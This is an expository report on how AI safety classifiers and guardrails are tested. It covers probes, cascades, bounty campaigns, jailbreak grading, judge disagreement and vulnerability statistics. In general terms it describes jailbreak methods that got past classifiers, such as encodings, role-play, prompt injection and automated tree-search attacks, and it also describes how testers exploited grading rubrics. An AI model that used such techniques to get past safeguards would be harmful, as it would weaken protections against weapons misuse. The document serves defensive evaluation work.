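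Testers who read the cases where two classifiers disagree, as well as counting them, can learn why the classifiers differ. McKenzie's team wrote about 100 difficult examples by hand to see what caused errors in their probe. The probe rated a question about collecting a food delivery through an emergency exit as high-stakes, but not after they removed the word "emergency". Humour and ethical-sounding language could lower the scores of high-stakes conversations. If the cheaper classifier's misses share a pattern like this, testers can collect more examples of it and measure how often it causes a miss.

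### Anthropic's tests on saved attacks

The most direct evidence about replacing classifiers with ones that need less computation comes from two rounds of tests at Anthropic. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025), Cunningham, Peng and colleagues tried to detect requests for help with biological weapons using computations that the protected model already performs. They trained several probes and, as another approach, retrained only the model's last layer as a classifier. For comparison, they trained separate classifiers of several sizes on the same data, about 70,000 synthetic prompts.

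The harmful test prompts included about 4,000 dangerous questions disguised in various ways and 2,500 prompts from earlier red-teaming. The team scored each classifier with a version of AUROC limited to false positive rates between 0.1% and 10%, since performance outside that range matters little for blocking.

The best probes performed about as well as a separate classifier that uses 2% as much compute as the protected model. The single retrained layer slightly outperformed one that uses 25% as much. A probe that averaged its scores over the whole prompt did worse than even the smallest separate classifier, so a linear probe can be competitive or poor depending on how it combines its scores.

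The retrained layer did as well on the final test as some fully trained classifiers, but its error was considerably higher than theirs on data like its training examples. If the team had tested only on that data, the layer would have looked much worse. The team suspect that it performed better on unfamiliar prompts because it was built on a larger model.

The team also used each low-compute classifier as the first stage of a cascade. The best cascades used less than a tenth of the compute needed to run the strongest classifier on every input, with no significant loss in performance. Some did slightly better than the strongest classifier alone, because the first stage screened out more inputs that the strongest classifier would have flagged wrongly than inputs it would have flagged correctly.

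These tests favored the new classifiers because the red-teamers had been attacking other systems and didn't know the probes existed. Red-teamers usually revise an attack many times before it gets past a classifier, and nobody had revised these attacks to get past a probe. Running both classifiers on the same attacks doesn't remove this bias. Cunningham and colleagues called for adaptive red-teaming before anyone relied on the results, and warned that a cascade gives attackers a weaker model to fool.

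The 2026 tests used about 7,000 red-team exchanges about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Cunningham and colleagues took these only from red-teamers whose work had never been used to train a classifier. They compared a probe on Claude Sonnet 4 with the two classifiers from their two-stage cascade, labelled small and extra-small, and set each of the three to refuse 0.1% of WildChat when running alone.

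A language model graded the answers against a list of the details that would make them harmful. An attack counted as successful if the answer was harmful and the classifier never flagged the exchange. About 1.4% of attacks succeeded against the probe that read all the model's layers. Probes that read fewer layers did worse. The full probe did better than the extra-small classifier and almost as well as the small one, while using a tiny fraction of the compute of either.

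This is strong evidence that the probe is a good classifier of existing attacks. If the 1.4% applies to all 7,000 exchanges, about 100 attacks got through, which would normally be enough to estimate the miss rate fairly precisely. But red-teamers often submit many versions of one idea, so the exchanges contain fewer than 7,000 independent tests. The team also shortened every exchange to at most 20,000 tokens, so the results don't show how the probe handles the very long prompts that defeated some of Google's probes.

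The probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did, even though all three refused the same share of WildChat. The matched rate doesn't show this difference because most people in WildChat aren't asking about microbiology. A service for biology students would need to calibrate the classifiers on its own users' questions. If it raised the probe's threshold to refuse fewer harmless questions, the probe would catch fewer attacks. The published comparison doesn't include the size of that drop.

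The team then averaged the scores of pairs of classifiers. Combining the probe with the small classifier let the fewest attacks through. Combining the small and extra-small classifiers took more compute but helped much less, probably because those two ranked the attacks more similarly, so averaging corrected fewer errors.

McKenzie's team similarly found that combining their probe with a one-billion-parameter language model worked better than using either alone, even though the language model performed worse than the probe on its own. But adding the probe to their strongest language model, Llama-3.3-70B, reduced the compute needed without improving accuracy.

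Anthropic's team chose each pair's weights using the same attacks they scored it on. A cleaner test would be to split the attacks by red-teamer, choose the weights on one half and report results on the other.

The largest claimed reduction in compute also comes from these tests. A cascade that ran the probe first and then used the averaged scores stopped more attacks than the small classifier alone, with a hundredth of the compute. The second stage uses almost all of the cascade's compute, so a hundredfold reduction means running that stage on about 1% of exchanges. In the production trial, the probe escalated 5.5% of exchanges, which corresponds to about an eighteenfold reduction.

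Catching saved attacks does not guarantee protection against new ones. The first stage of Anthropic's earlier two-stage cascade flagged the vast majority of saved attacks, but expert red-teamers still found universal jailbreaks for the system.

### Training data can decide the comparison

The GuardChain study shows that the ranking of cheap and expensive classifiers can depend on their training data. Majhi's team first trained and tested classifiers on a random mix of prompts from nine public collections. Their decision-tree classifier, which runs on an ordinary processor, had an F1 score of 0.968. On these attacks, which were similar to those in the training data, a version of Google's two-billion-parameter Gemma model scored only slightly higher, at 0.974, and cost about five times as much to run.

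When the team trained on four of the collections and tested on the other five, the decision-tree classifier caught 26% of attacks and Gemma caught 66%. When the team instead disguised the spelling of the original prompts, the decision-tree classifier did better, scoring 0.948 to Gemma's 0.687.

Cheap classifiers trained only on the four collections seem to handle new attacks badly. The high score on oddly spelled prompts in the main results, however, probably came from training on disguised examples. In an appendix, a classifier that is evidently a decision tree, trained only on normally spelled prompts, scores 0.346 on the disguised ones. Gemma might have done much better on disguised prompts with the same training.

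Training data had an equally large effect on the new-attack test. Training Gemma on the mix of all nine collections raised its F1 score on the five meant to be unfamiliar from 0.795 to 0.997. About 70% of the mix went into training, so Gemma had probably been trained on most of the test prompts. The decision-tree classifier's score rose from 0.412 to 0.991.

The cascade's second stage may have had the same advantage. This small neural network caught 97.5% of the attacks in the five collections when it ran on every input, but the team used one trained copy for all their tests. If they trained that copy on the full mix, it had already seen many of these attacks, while the first stage had not. The first stage would still have failed to escalate attacks, but the second stage might catch a smaller share of new attacks.

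McKenzie's comparison has a milder version of this problem. Adding 32 labelled examples from the setting where a probe would be used made it noticeably better, and with more examples it overtook the best language model. But that language model had only instructions, and the team didn't give the other, fine-tuned language models the new examples either. The result shows that operators can improve a probe with a few labelled examples of their own, but the probe might not still win if its competitors received the same data.

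To find out whether a classifier that needs less compute outperforms another because of its design, testers have to train both on the same examples and leave whole families of attack out of the training data. An operator choosing between two finished products can't do this, and may not need to, but can still write new test examples that neither developer could have used.

### Checking what the first stage let through

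In most of the comparisons so far, the cheap classifier is treated as a replacement for the expensive one. In a cascade, the cheap classifier runs at a lower threshold. Testers should repeat the paired comparison at that threshold to find which items the expensive classifier would catch but the first stage would fail to escalate.

Suppose that, in the invented example above, the cheap classifier escalates 885 of the 900 exchanges the expensive one would catch after its threshold is lowered. The cascade misses the other 15, or 1.7% of what the expensive classifier would catch alone. If 12 of them are in languages other than English, recall for those languages falls from 90% to 78%. The operator could lower the threshold further for those languages, or send all exchanges in them straight to the expensive classifier.

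A labelled set can reveal only the kinds of miss that its creators thought to include. An operator can look for other kinds by running the second-stage classifier on a random sample of live exchanges that the first stage did not escalate, then having people review whatever it flags. This is the most direct way to see what the first stage misses in practice, but harmful exchanges are so rare that the sample has to be very large.

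In the earlier example of a million exchanges, the first stage let through 949,915, and ten of them were harmful. A random sample of 10,000 would contain no harmful exchanges about nine times out of ten. A clean sample would therefore be nearly worthless as evidence. When testers find no cases in a sample of $n$, a standard rule of thumb says that the true rate is probably below

$$\frac{3}{n}$$

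with 95% confidence. For a sample of 10,000 this is 0.03%, which would allow about 285 missed harmful exchanges. The example contains only 100 harmful exchanges in total.

The operator would have to sample about 285,000 exchanges to expect to find three of the ten, which would cancel much of the saving. It is more practical to keep sampling after launch. Checking 1% of unescalated exchanges would add about 19% to the second stage's workload. After 30 million exchanges, the samples would contain about three of the first stage's misses, so this check is too slow to replace testing before launch. If checking every unescalated exchange would produce 500 false positives per million exchanges, the samples would give reviewers about 150 over the same period.

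Operators can find misses faster by sampling more heavily where they expect them. Suppose 50,000 of the unescalated exchanges scored just below the threshold. The operator could check 10% of these and 0.5% of the rest, which is about as many exchanges as checking 1% of everything. If eight of the ten misses scored just below the threshold, this would find about eight times as many as a uniform sample.

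The results then have to be weighted. If the operator checks exchange $i$ with probability $p_i$, the estimated number of misses is

$$\hat{M} = \sum_i \frac{1}{p_i}$$

where the sum runs over the confirmed misses in the sample. One miss from just below the threshold counts as ten, because the operator checked a tenth of those exchanges. One from the rest counts as 200. Without the weights, the operator would overestimate the importance of near misses.

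Sampling the lowest scores also remains important, because most of the attacks that GuardChain's first stage missed had scored well below its escalation band. An operator who checked only scores just below the band would have overlooked them. Even one confirmed miss with a very low score is worth investigating, since it may represent many others.

Even a large sample finds only the misses that the expensive classifier can recognise. The sampling check therefore measures what the operator loses by adding a first stage, not how much the whole guardrail misses. In the table of 1,000 exchanges, it cannot reveal the 50 that neither classifier catches. Reviewers could find some of these by reading a small number of exchanges that the expensive classifier had cleared, or by following up reports of misuse.

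OpenAI's biology monitor needs a different comparison before launch because its two tiers perform different tasks, rather than the same task at different costs. As Cunningham and colleagues note, OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes the first tier as a fast classifier that checks only whether content is related to biology. The second tier, a reasoning model, decides whether that content is dangerous. Matching their false positive rates would make no sense, since nearly everything a perfect topic classifier escalates is harmless.

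The separate recall figures for ChatGPT agent, 96.0% for the topic classifier and 83.8% for the reasoning model, don't show how many dangerous conversations the topic classifier does not pass to the reasoning model. To find out, OpenAI could run the same dangerous conversations through the reasoning model alone and then through both tiers. If the topic classifier missed 4% of the conversations that the reasoning model would have caught, recall would fall from 83.8% to about 80.4%. The loss could be much larger on deliberately disguised conversations, even if the average loss were that small.

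The live check works for this design with little change. OpenAI uses several topic classifiers for GPT-6 Astra, so the sample would come from conversations that none of them escalated. Most of these would have nothing to do with biology, which would make a uniform sample especially inefficient. Sampling more from nearby subjects, such as chemistry, medicine and agriculture, would give the reasoning model a better chance of finding dangerous biology that the topic classifiers had misclassified.

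## How are adversarial tests set up and graded?

After people or programs attack a guarded model, the developer has to decide which attempts succeeded. This can be difficult because the model may agree to help but then give an answer that is vague, wrong or off topic. Testers therefore compare each answer with one from a similar model without safeguards.

### Setting up a campaign

Anthropic has published its procedure in detail. In the version Cunningham and colleagues used, testers receive eight target requests about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and look for a single way of prompting that gets detailed answers to all eight.

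The choice of requests strongly affects the result. In an earlier campaign with ten requests, Sharma and colleagues received more than 30 reports with a passing answer to the easiest request and only four for the hardest. They recommend choosing questions that a malicious person would need answered.

The developer then puts each request to a helpful-only model, which has learned to help but not to refuse. Another language model lists the specific technical points in five of the helpful-only model's answers and combines those that recur into a rubric. The rubric leaves out general knowledge, safety advice and words from the request, so a refusal or a broad overview should score very little.

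Even an unguarded answer typically covers only about two-thirds of the rubric's topics, so the pass mark depends on the average unguarded score. If that average is $\alpha$ topics, a passing answer in Sharma's campaign had to cover at least

$$\lceil \alpha/2 \rceil$$

topics, which is half the average, rounded up. For one request, the rubric had 12 topics and unguarded answers covered 9.2 on average, so 5 topics were enough.

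Cunningham's team call an attack a high-risk vulnerability if it passes on more than five of the eight requests. An attack therefore qualifies if it gets half the detail of an unguarded model's answers on six requests, but not if it gets complete answers to only five.

Testers get access to the guarded model, submit the answers they extracted and report how long the attack took to develop. The top bounty was between $25,000 and $35,000, depending on the campaign. The team counted queries only from users who had more than 5% of their queries refused by the classifiers, since some people might have joined for reasons other than red-teaming.

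Before testing the two-stage cascade, the team replaced four of the requests and let testers practise on the old ones with the grading rubrics visible. The team paid more for universal attacks than for narrower ones, and added a bonus for answers with at least three-quarters of the detail an unguarded model would give. These changes probably encouraged more serious attacks, but they also made the test different from the one earlier systems faced.

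### The 2025 campaign

This procedure developed from the campaign that Sharma and colleagues reported in January 2025. Anthropic received 800 applications and invited 405 people. The team counted 183 as active because they sent at least 15 queries and triggered the classifiers at least three times.

Over two months, these testers attacked a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet protected by an input classifier and an output classifier. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 per report and paid $95,000 in total. It told the testers how the system was built. For most of the campaign, it also told them which answers had passed and let them resubmit once, which gave them more reliable feedback than real attackers would usually get.

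The team estimated the hours from usage logs. They divided time into slots, counted the slots in which each tester sent a query, and chose the slot length that best matched the hours 69 testers reported in a survey. This gave an estimate of 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. If the testers overstated their hours, the estimate is too high.

None of the 113 reports had passing answers to all ten requests, and nine had them for more than six. When the team required as much detail as an unguarded model gives, no report succeeded on more than five requests, and the best tester reached only six by combining several attacks.

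The guardrail in this campaign refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which made it impractical to launch. An improved version flagged about 1.7% and stopped more of the saved attacks, but the testers had not designed those attacks to beat it.

An apparent universal jailbreak in one report resulted from a software error that let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer. A test of the classifier alone would have missed the error.

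The most successful testers mainly exploited the grading. Some rephrased a dangerous request as a harmless one on a related subject, while others got very long answers that mentioned many of the rubric's topics. One answer scored 8 out of 12 even though neither it nor the prompt mentioned the dangerous substance. Sharma's team judged many of these answers much less useful to an attacker than their scores implied.

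The team also replayed a tenth of the testers' prompts against several versions of the system. Only about 16% succeeded against a helpful-only model, probably because testers had changed the questions so much to get past the classifiers. With both classifiers in place, 0.5% succeeded, about 97% fewer than against the helpful-only model. The 99.5% failure rate overstates the guardrail's effect, since most of the prompts also failed without it.

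Simon Willison, a software developer, objected on his blog to the focus on universal jailbreaks. He argued that an attack that worked on only some questions would still reveal worrying gaps. Sharma's team focused on universal jailbreaks because a person without expertise would need help with most steps of a weapons project. In their simplified model, an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. For ten independent steps, the chance of getting every answer is $0.6^{10}$, or about 0.6%. But an attacker who already knows nine of the steps needs only one answer, so Willison's objection is stronger when the attacker has some expertise.

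Anthropic then ran a public demonstration from 3 to 10 February 2025, with eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent roughly 3,700 hours on it. Nobody passed all eight in the first five days, but four participants did over the next two. Anthropic judged one of their attacks universal and another borderline, and paid the four winners $55,000. The successful methods included encodings, role-play, harmless substitutes for dangerous words and prompt injection (planting instructions for the model in the text it reads).

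An automatic grader told participants whether each answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker might have to try the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged throughout the demonstration, although in a live service it could have updated them after seeing an attack. The demonstration was therefore easier to beat than a live service with the same classifiers. Participants found a universal jailbreak within a week, but the earlier campaign had not produced one in two months.

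### When a jailbreak gets a bad answer

Counting every answer that isn't a refusal as a successful attack can exaggerate what an attacker gains. Souly, Lu and Bowen (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, found that existing grading methods rated jailbreaks as significantly more effective than human judges did, partly because jailbreaks that overcame a model's trained refusals tended to make the model less capable.

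This loss is hard to measure on weapons questions because few people can tell whether the answers are correct. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) instead used harmless mathematics and biology questions with known answers. They made models refuse these questions, through instructions or extra training, then used eight kinds of jailbreak to get answers anyway. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they reworded school mathematics problems to mention crimes, which triggered the model's existing refusals.

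If $B$ is the original model's accuracy and $J$ is its accuracy on the questions it answers after a jailbreak, the jailbreak tax is

$$\frac{B-J}{B}$$

Llama 3.1 70B normally solved about 94% of the school mathematics problems. One attack, in which a program repeatedly rewrote the prompt, reduced this accuracy by 91%, which implies that the model solved only about 8% of the problems. Overriding the instruction to refuse did not reduce accuracy, so the loss came from the way the other attacks changed the prompt. Some attacks got Claude 3.5 Haiku to answer more than 99% of the time but reduced its accuracy by up to 26%.

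Nikolić's team found no clear relationship between how often an attack succeeded and how much it reduced the model's accuracy, so a high success rate is little evidence that the answers are useful. Larger models did not consistently lose less accuracy either, although all the models in the study are now old.

Cunningham and colleagues found similar losses in Claude Opus 4. Its accuracy on a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and to 49% under another, relative losses of about 56% and 34%. Developers shouldn't rely on this loss for protection, because attackers may find methods that reduce accuracy less.

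Requiring specific details in a rubric reduces the problem but doesn't solve it, because an answer can contain most of the expected details and still get one essential step wrong. Even a flawed answer can be important evidence in a test of the guardrail, since it may show where a better attack could get through.

### An automated campaign

Programs can try thousands of target requests, far more than the few that people can try thoroughly. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested three Anthropic models on 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, from privacy violations to cybersecurity. The attacks were run with HackAgent, a tool in which one language model attacks another. An attack counted as successful only if at least four of five judge models classified the answer as harmful.

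In tree search, the attacking model writes several versions of a request and develops the most promising ones. In the persuasion attacks, it rewrites the request once, without feedback from the target. The static attacks disguise requests with fixed encodings or templates.

| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search succeeded | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| Persuasion succeeded | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
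| Static attacks succeeded | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not run |
| Attempts that got any answer | 91.0% | 56.1% | 76.4% |
| Tree search, answered attempts only | 10.1% | 9.7% | 12.1% |
| Persuasion, answered attempts only | 3.1% | 0.7% | 9.5% |

Static attacks almost never worked in about 47,000 attempts on each of two models. An adaptive program could get past the same models on at least 5% of requests, so a developer who tested only with static attacks would have seen almost no sign of this weakness.

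Fable 5 seems much more resistant to tree search than Opus 4.8, but it also gave no answer far more often. When it did answer, tree search succeeded almost as often as against Opus 4.8. Not answering does protect against attacks, though it may also mean refusing harmless requests. But Fable 5 did much better than the other models against persuasion, even on the attempts it answered.

Franco did not model production safeguards such as output filters and monitoring, so these success rates don't measure how often the attacks would get past Anthropic's complete guardrails. Some safeguards might still have affected the results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 describes extra protection in biology and cybersecurity, and Fable 5 has similar protection. Tree search succeeded on 11.4% of cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8 but on about 1% of those to either Fable model. The published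 results don't separate the model's refusals from blocks by an outside classifier.

The comparison between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 is also uncertain because Franco used a newer attacking model against Fable 5.1, which may have been more persuasive. He argues that this doesn't explain the difference, because a better attacker should have improved every kind of attack, and the gap in tree search disappears once unanswered attempts are excluded. But his table still shows a gap, of 9.7% against 12.1%, and a better attacker need not improve equally at every kind of attack. Rerunning the Fable 5 test with the newer attacker would settle whether the attacker explains the difference.

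### Judges that disagree

Automated campaigns produce too many answers for people to grade, so testers use language models as judges. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* introduced one such judge, and *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reproduces its instructions. The judge decides whether the model refused, then rates how convincing and how specific the answer was, each from 1 to 5. When in doubt, it should give the higher score. It must mention errors in its explanation but does not score accuracy separately, even though a wrong answer can be both convincing and specific.

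Automatic graders can also refuse to grade a submission. In Anthropic's public demonstration, this happened with about 1% of submissions overall and 10% for one question. Anthropic estimated that fixing the grader would have changed 0.26% of all outcomes, but one wrong grade could matter in a contest with only four winners.

*ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) used three models as judges to grade the same answers on a five-point scale, from an explicit refusal (1) to complete, usable content (5). An attack counted as successful if at least two judges gave the answer 4 or more. In 15 conversations, four attacks succeeded, and all three judges agreed on each. Most disagreements were about whether a refusal deserved a 1 or a 2, which does not affect whether an attack counts as successful. The study is too small to show how often judges disagree about answers near the success threshold.

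Each judge in *ADVERSA* also graded its own answers. A model might grade its own answers more leniently, but there was too little data to tell. Developers can avoid self-grading by using judges from other companies, although those judges may still make some of the same mistakes.

The judges in Franco's larger study disagreed substantially. Among 6,840 answers that a preliminary scorer had flagged as possible successes, GPT-6 Astra Pro judged 66.5% harmful and Gemini 3.8 Flash only 20.0%. The other three judges' rates were much closer to GPT-6 Astra Pro's. Because Gemini judged so few answers harmful, meeting the four-of-five rule usually required all four other judges to agree.

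The number of votes required greatly affects the measured success rate. These figures combine tree search and persuasion:

| Judges who must agree | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 2 of 5 | 9.91% | 4.13% | 9.75% |
| At least 3 of 5 | 8.68% | 3.53% | 9.35% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| All 5 | 1.37% | 0.82% | 4.11% |

Opus 4.8's success rate is seven times as high under the most lenient rule in the table as under the strictest. Fable 5 does best under every rule, so that result is fairly reliable, but the order of the other two depends on the rule. Testers should choose a rule before they see the results, and publish the individual votes so that others can apply a different one.

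Like the second stage of a cascade, the panel can't recover attacks that the preliminary scorer missed. For tree search on Fable 5.1, Franco used the attacking model itself as the scorer, and the panel confirmed 93.8% of the attacks that scorer flagged. For the other two models, which had a different scorer, the panel confirmed only 54% to 60%. The higher rate may only mean that the Fable 5.1 scorer was stricter and missed more real successes.

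Human reviewers also need to check whole answers. Franco read a small sample of answers that all five judges had labelled harmful. About a fifth began by refusing, criticising the request or presenting the subject as education, but most of these then supplied the forbidden information. A reviewer who read only the openings would have wrongly overruled the judges. Nobody has yet checked a large sample of the tree-search and persuasion results by hand.

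### What different testers find

Human testers in a bounty programme are good at finding weaknesses that the developer didn't think to test. In the 2025 campaign they found the software error and the flaws in the rubric as well as weaknesses in the classifiers. But they also respond to what the developer pays for. Sharma's team note that testers could earn the bounty with half the detail an unguarded model would give, so they had little reason to look for more powerful attacks.

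Automated attacks are better for finding the subjects a system handles badly. Franco's attacks succeeded against Fable 5.1 on 45.6% of requests about psychological manipulation, and against Fable 5 on more than a fifth of requests about misinformation. A campaign with eight questions about weapons could not have revealed either weakness.

The model that writes the attacks can fail in ways that make the target seem safer than it is. When Owiredu-Ashley tried using GPT-4 as the attacker, GPT-4 refused about 85% of requests to write attacks. He trained another model to write them, but in long conversations during early trials, that model gradually drifted from its goal and began thanking the target for its thoughtful replies. In the final experiment, it still refused to attack three times, always when the target was Gemini. Testers should therefore report how many attacks reached each target.

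Automated attacks can appear to succeed without getting an answer to the original harmful request. Sharma and colleagues found many such cases among the attacks they generated with a language model to train their classifiers. Training on them made the classifiers worse, so the team began checking each answer against one from a helpful-only model.

Experts with more time and better tools may find jailbreaks that a bounty programme misses. No bounty submission against Cunningham's two-stage cascade got answers to all eight requests with detail similar to an unguarded model's. Experts working outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools. Anthropic would have overestimated the cascade's robustness if it had relied on the bounty result alone. For Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, Anthropic used the UK's AI Security Institute,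 a bug bounty, its own staff and other outside testers.

### Testing agents

Grading can be easier when the guarded model works as an agent, using tools to carry out a task over many steps. In a cybersecurity test, the task might be to break into a practice system. A program can check whether the agent succeeded, so nobody has to judge how convincing an answer is. If the attack on the guardrails makes the model much less capable, the agent will probably fail the task.

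When an agent fails a task, it can be hard to tell whether the guardrail stopped it or the task was too difficult. Testers can reduce this doubt by choosing tasks that a weaker model can usually finish without the guardrail. If the weaker model finishes 19 of 20 tasks and the stronger, guarded model finishes only two under attack, the stronger model probably did not fail for lack of skill. The jailbreak might still have made it less capable, which testers can check by running the same attack with the guardrail switched off.

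According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5, when classifiers flag a cybersecurity task, a less capable model, Opus 4.8, takes over. Fable 5 therefore performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on ordinary cybersecurity tests. Mythos 5, which is the same model without those safeguards, does far better on skills such as developing exploits (programs that take advantage of software flaws). If a task is easy enough for Opus 4.8, the agent might finish it even though the classifiers worked, so testers have to record which model did the work and count a handover as a block.

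An agent also gives the guardrail more chances to intervene. If each step of an attack has a 90% chance of getting past the classifiers, and the steps are independent, the chance of completing 20 steps without a block is $0.9^{20}$, or about 12%. The real chance could be much higher if the same disguise works at every step, or if the attacker can retry after a block. Testers should therefore run whole tasks instead of estimating the result from single requests.

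Anthropic concluded that breaking Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards was "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". Testers can use easy tasks to find such breaks, but not to determine how much harm a break could do. An attack might leave the model able to finish work that Opus 4.8 could do, but not the harder work that made the extra safeguards necessary. To find out, testers would need to repeat a successful attack on harder tasks and compare the results with Mythos 5's.

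## How much adversarial testing is enough?

No set number of hours or attempts is enough, because the result depends heavily on who is attacking. Developers can measure the effort put into a campaign, count the weaknesses it found and calculate how much of the result might be luck, but they can't tell from this what a more skilled attacker would find. They therefore have to decide before testing starts which attackers the guardrail should withstand, and for how long.

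### Measures of effort

Developers often report the total hours that testers spent, but the total doesn't show how the testers divided the time. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that people spent 1,736 hours attacking their production system. The testers found one high-risk vulnerability, defined as an attack that succeeds on more than five of the eight target requests. That attack took 30 hours to develop. If a hundred testers had split the total equally, each would have stopped after about 17 hours, and probably nobody would have finished the attack. The team also estimated the total from the five-minute periods in which testers sent queries, so the total leaves out long stretches of planning or programming between queries.

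Attempts are easier to count, but the effort behind each can range from rewording a sentence to a day's work. In the public bounty for Claude Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, Anthropic counted about 100,000 attempts in roughly 1,000 hours, an average of one every 36 seconds. Some of the tasks required long sequences of actions, so many of these attempts were presumably quick variations that the guardrail blocked early.

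The number of testers can be a poor measure of how thorough the testing was, because a few people may find all the flaws. In Anthropic's public demonstration of February 2025, only four of the 339 participants got past all eight questions. A random sample of 30 participants would have had about a 69% chance of including none of those four.

The time to the first break is closer to what an attacker cares about, but it counts only the attackers who succeeded. The 30-hour figure for the production system leaves out roughly 1,700 other hours of testing, in which nobody else found a high-risk vulnerability. The shortest time also tends to fall as testers find more vulnerabilities, just as the fastest of a hundred runners is usually faster than the fastest of three. Cunningham's team note that 30 hours was the longest minimum of the four systems they tested, but it was also the only discovery time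 for that system. Testers found two vulnerabilities in the exchange classifier. One took 100 hours, and the other must have taken less than 30, because the production system had the longest minimum.

Cunningham's team mainly compares systems by the number of high-risk vulnerabilities per thousand queries, because some campaigns were much larger than others. This rate gives the same weight to an attack that succeeds on six requests as to one that succeeds on all eight. It also depends on which users are counted. The team left out users who had few refusals, which would exclude a skilled attacker who rarely triggered the classifier. A stricter classifier could also appear more robust because it brought more users into the count.

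Another option is to estimate how much it costs to break a model's guardrails. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, measured what an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks from four models. Testers broke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each, but did not break Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Prices make it easy to compare very different jailbreaks, but for an unbroken model the test gives only a minimum price, which depends on how much the testers tried. The price also applies only to the first attacker, because others can copy a published jailbreak for almost nothing.

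### Four campaigns compared

Cunningham and colleagues ran a red-teaming campaign against each of their four systems. The intervals in the last column are calculated from their counts.

| System | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per thousand queries | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 0.010 to 0.032 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 0.001 to 0.032 |
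| Two-stage cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 0.003 to 0.021 |
| Production system | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.0001 to 0.028 |

These are exact Poisson intervals, which suit counts of rare events that occur independently at a constant rate. For the production system, the upper limit is the rate at which testers would have had only a 2.5% chance of finding one vulnerability or none. If they should have found $\lambda$ on average, that chance is

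$$e^{-\lambda}(1+\lambda) = 0.025$$

which gives $\lambda \approx 5.57$. Dividing by 198 thousand queries gives 0.028 per thousand. The same calculation at the other end, for the chance of finding at least one, gives the lower limit.

All four intervals overlap, so the counts don't establish the ranking. Intervals can overlap slightly even when a difference is real, but comparing the last-generation and production systems directly leads to the same conclusion. Their campaigns found 14 vulnerabilities in total, and the production system received 22% of the queries. If the two systems were equally weak, the production system would have had about three of the 14 on average, and one or none about 15% of the time.

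A longer campaign might have shown whether the production system was less vulnerable than the other system. If testers had sent it 695,000 queries and kept finding vulnerabilities at the same rate, they would have found three or four, compared with 13 in the other system. If the two systems were equally vulnerable, a split of 13 to four, or one even more favorable to the production system, would happen only about 2% of the time.

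The evidence is somewhat better that the three newer systems, as a group, improved on the oldest. Testers found eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries to the newer systems and 13 in 695,000 queries to the oldest. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in the same direction about 4% of the time. All three newer systems read the request and the answer together, so the result modestly supports exchange classifiers, but it doesn't help rank the three.

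The intervals are also too narrow, because several versions of one tester's idea may each be counted as a separate vulnerability. If the 13 vulnerabilities in the oldest system came from only five separate ideas, the uncertainty would be closer to that of a count of five, and the interval would widen to about 0.006 to 0.044. Developers could help readers judge this by publishing how many testers found the vulnerabilities and how many general methods those testers used.

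The campaigns also differed in ways that the intervals don't account for. Anthropic changed the bounties and half of the target requests before testing the two-stage cascade, and testers then found vulnerabilities at almost exactly the same rate as in the exchange classifier. The cascade may be the stronger system if the changes made testers more effective, as Anthropic intended, or the weaker one if the new requests were harder.

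The protected model also changed, from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Opus 4 and later to Sonnet 4.5. The team argue that the first change made little difference, because earlier work had found that robustness depends mainly on the classifiers.

The fairest comparison is between the two-stage cascade and the production system, since Anthropic used the revised rules for both. Testers found five vulnerabilities in the cascade and one in the production system. If the systems were equally weak, a result at least this favourable to the production system would happen about half the time, so the counts do not show that it is more robust. The strongest argument for the production system is that it uses an eighth of the compute and testers found no sign that it was weaker.

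The bounty programme found five vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries, but experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks in the two-stage cascade. Their findings are a larger problem for the bounty's figures than sampling error. A longer bounty would have narrowed the interval around the bounty hunters' success rate, but that rate was not a good guide to what the experts could do.

### When testers find nothing

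Suppose each attempt has the same small chance $p$ of success. The chance that $n$ attempts all fail is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

By the rule of three, if n attempts produce no successes, the true success rate is probably below 3/n. The same rule applies to a clean sample of live traffic. The 100,000 attempts in the public bounty for Fable 5's safeguards produced no universal jailbreak, so the true rate for those testers is probably below 0.03 per thousand attempts.

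That limit is less reassuring than it sounds, because a system can easily withstand 100,000 attempts and still have weaknesses that a longer campaign would find. Testers of the last-generation system found high-risk vulnerabilities at a rate of 0.019 per thousand queries. Had they stopped at 100,000 queries, they would have had about a 15% chance of finding none. Only four of the 13 vulnerabilities they found worked on all eight requests, and the shorter campaign would have had a better than even chance of missing all four. The rates for the two campaigns aren't directly comparable, though, because an attempt at a cyber task isn't equivalent to one query about weapons.

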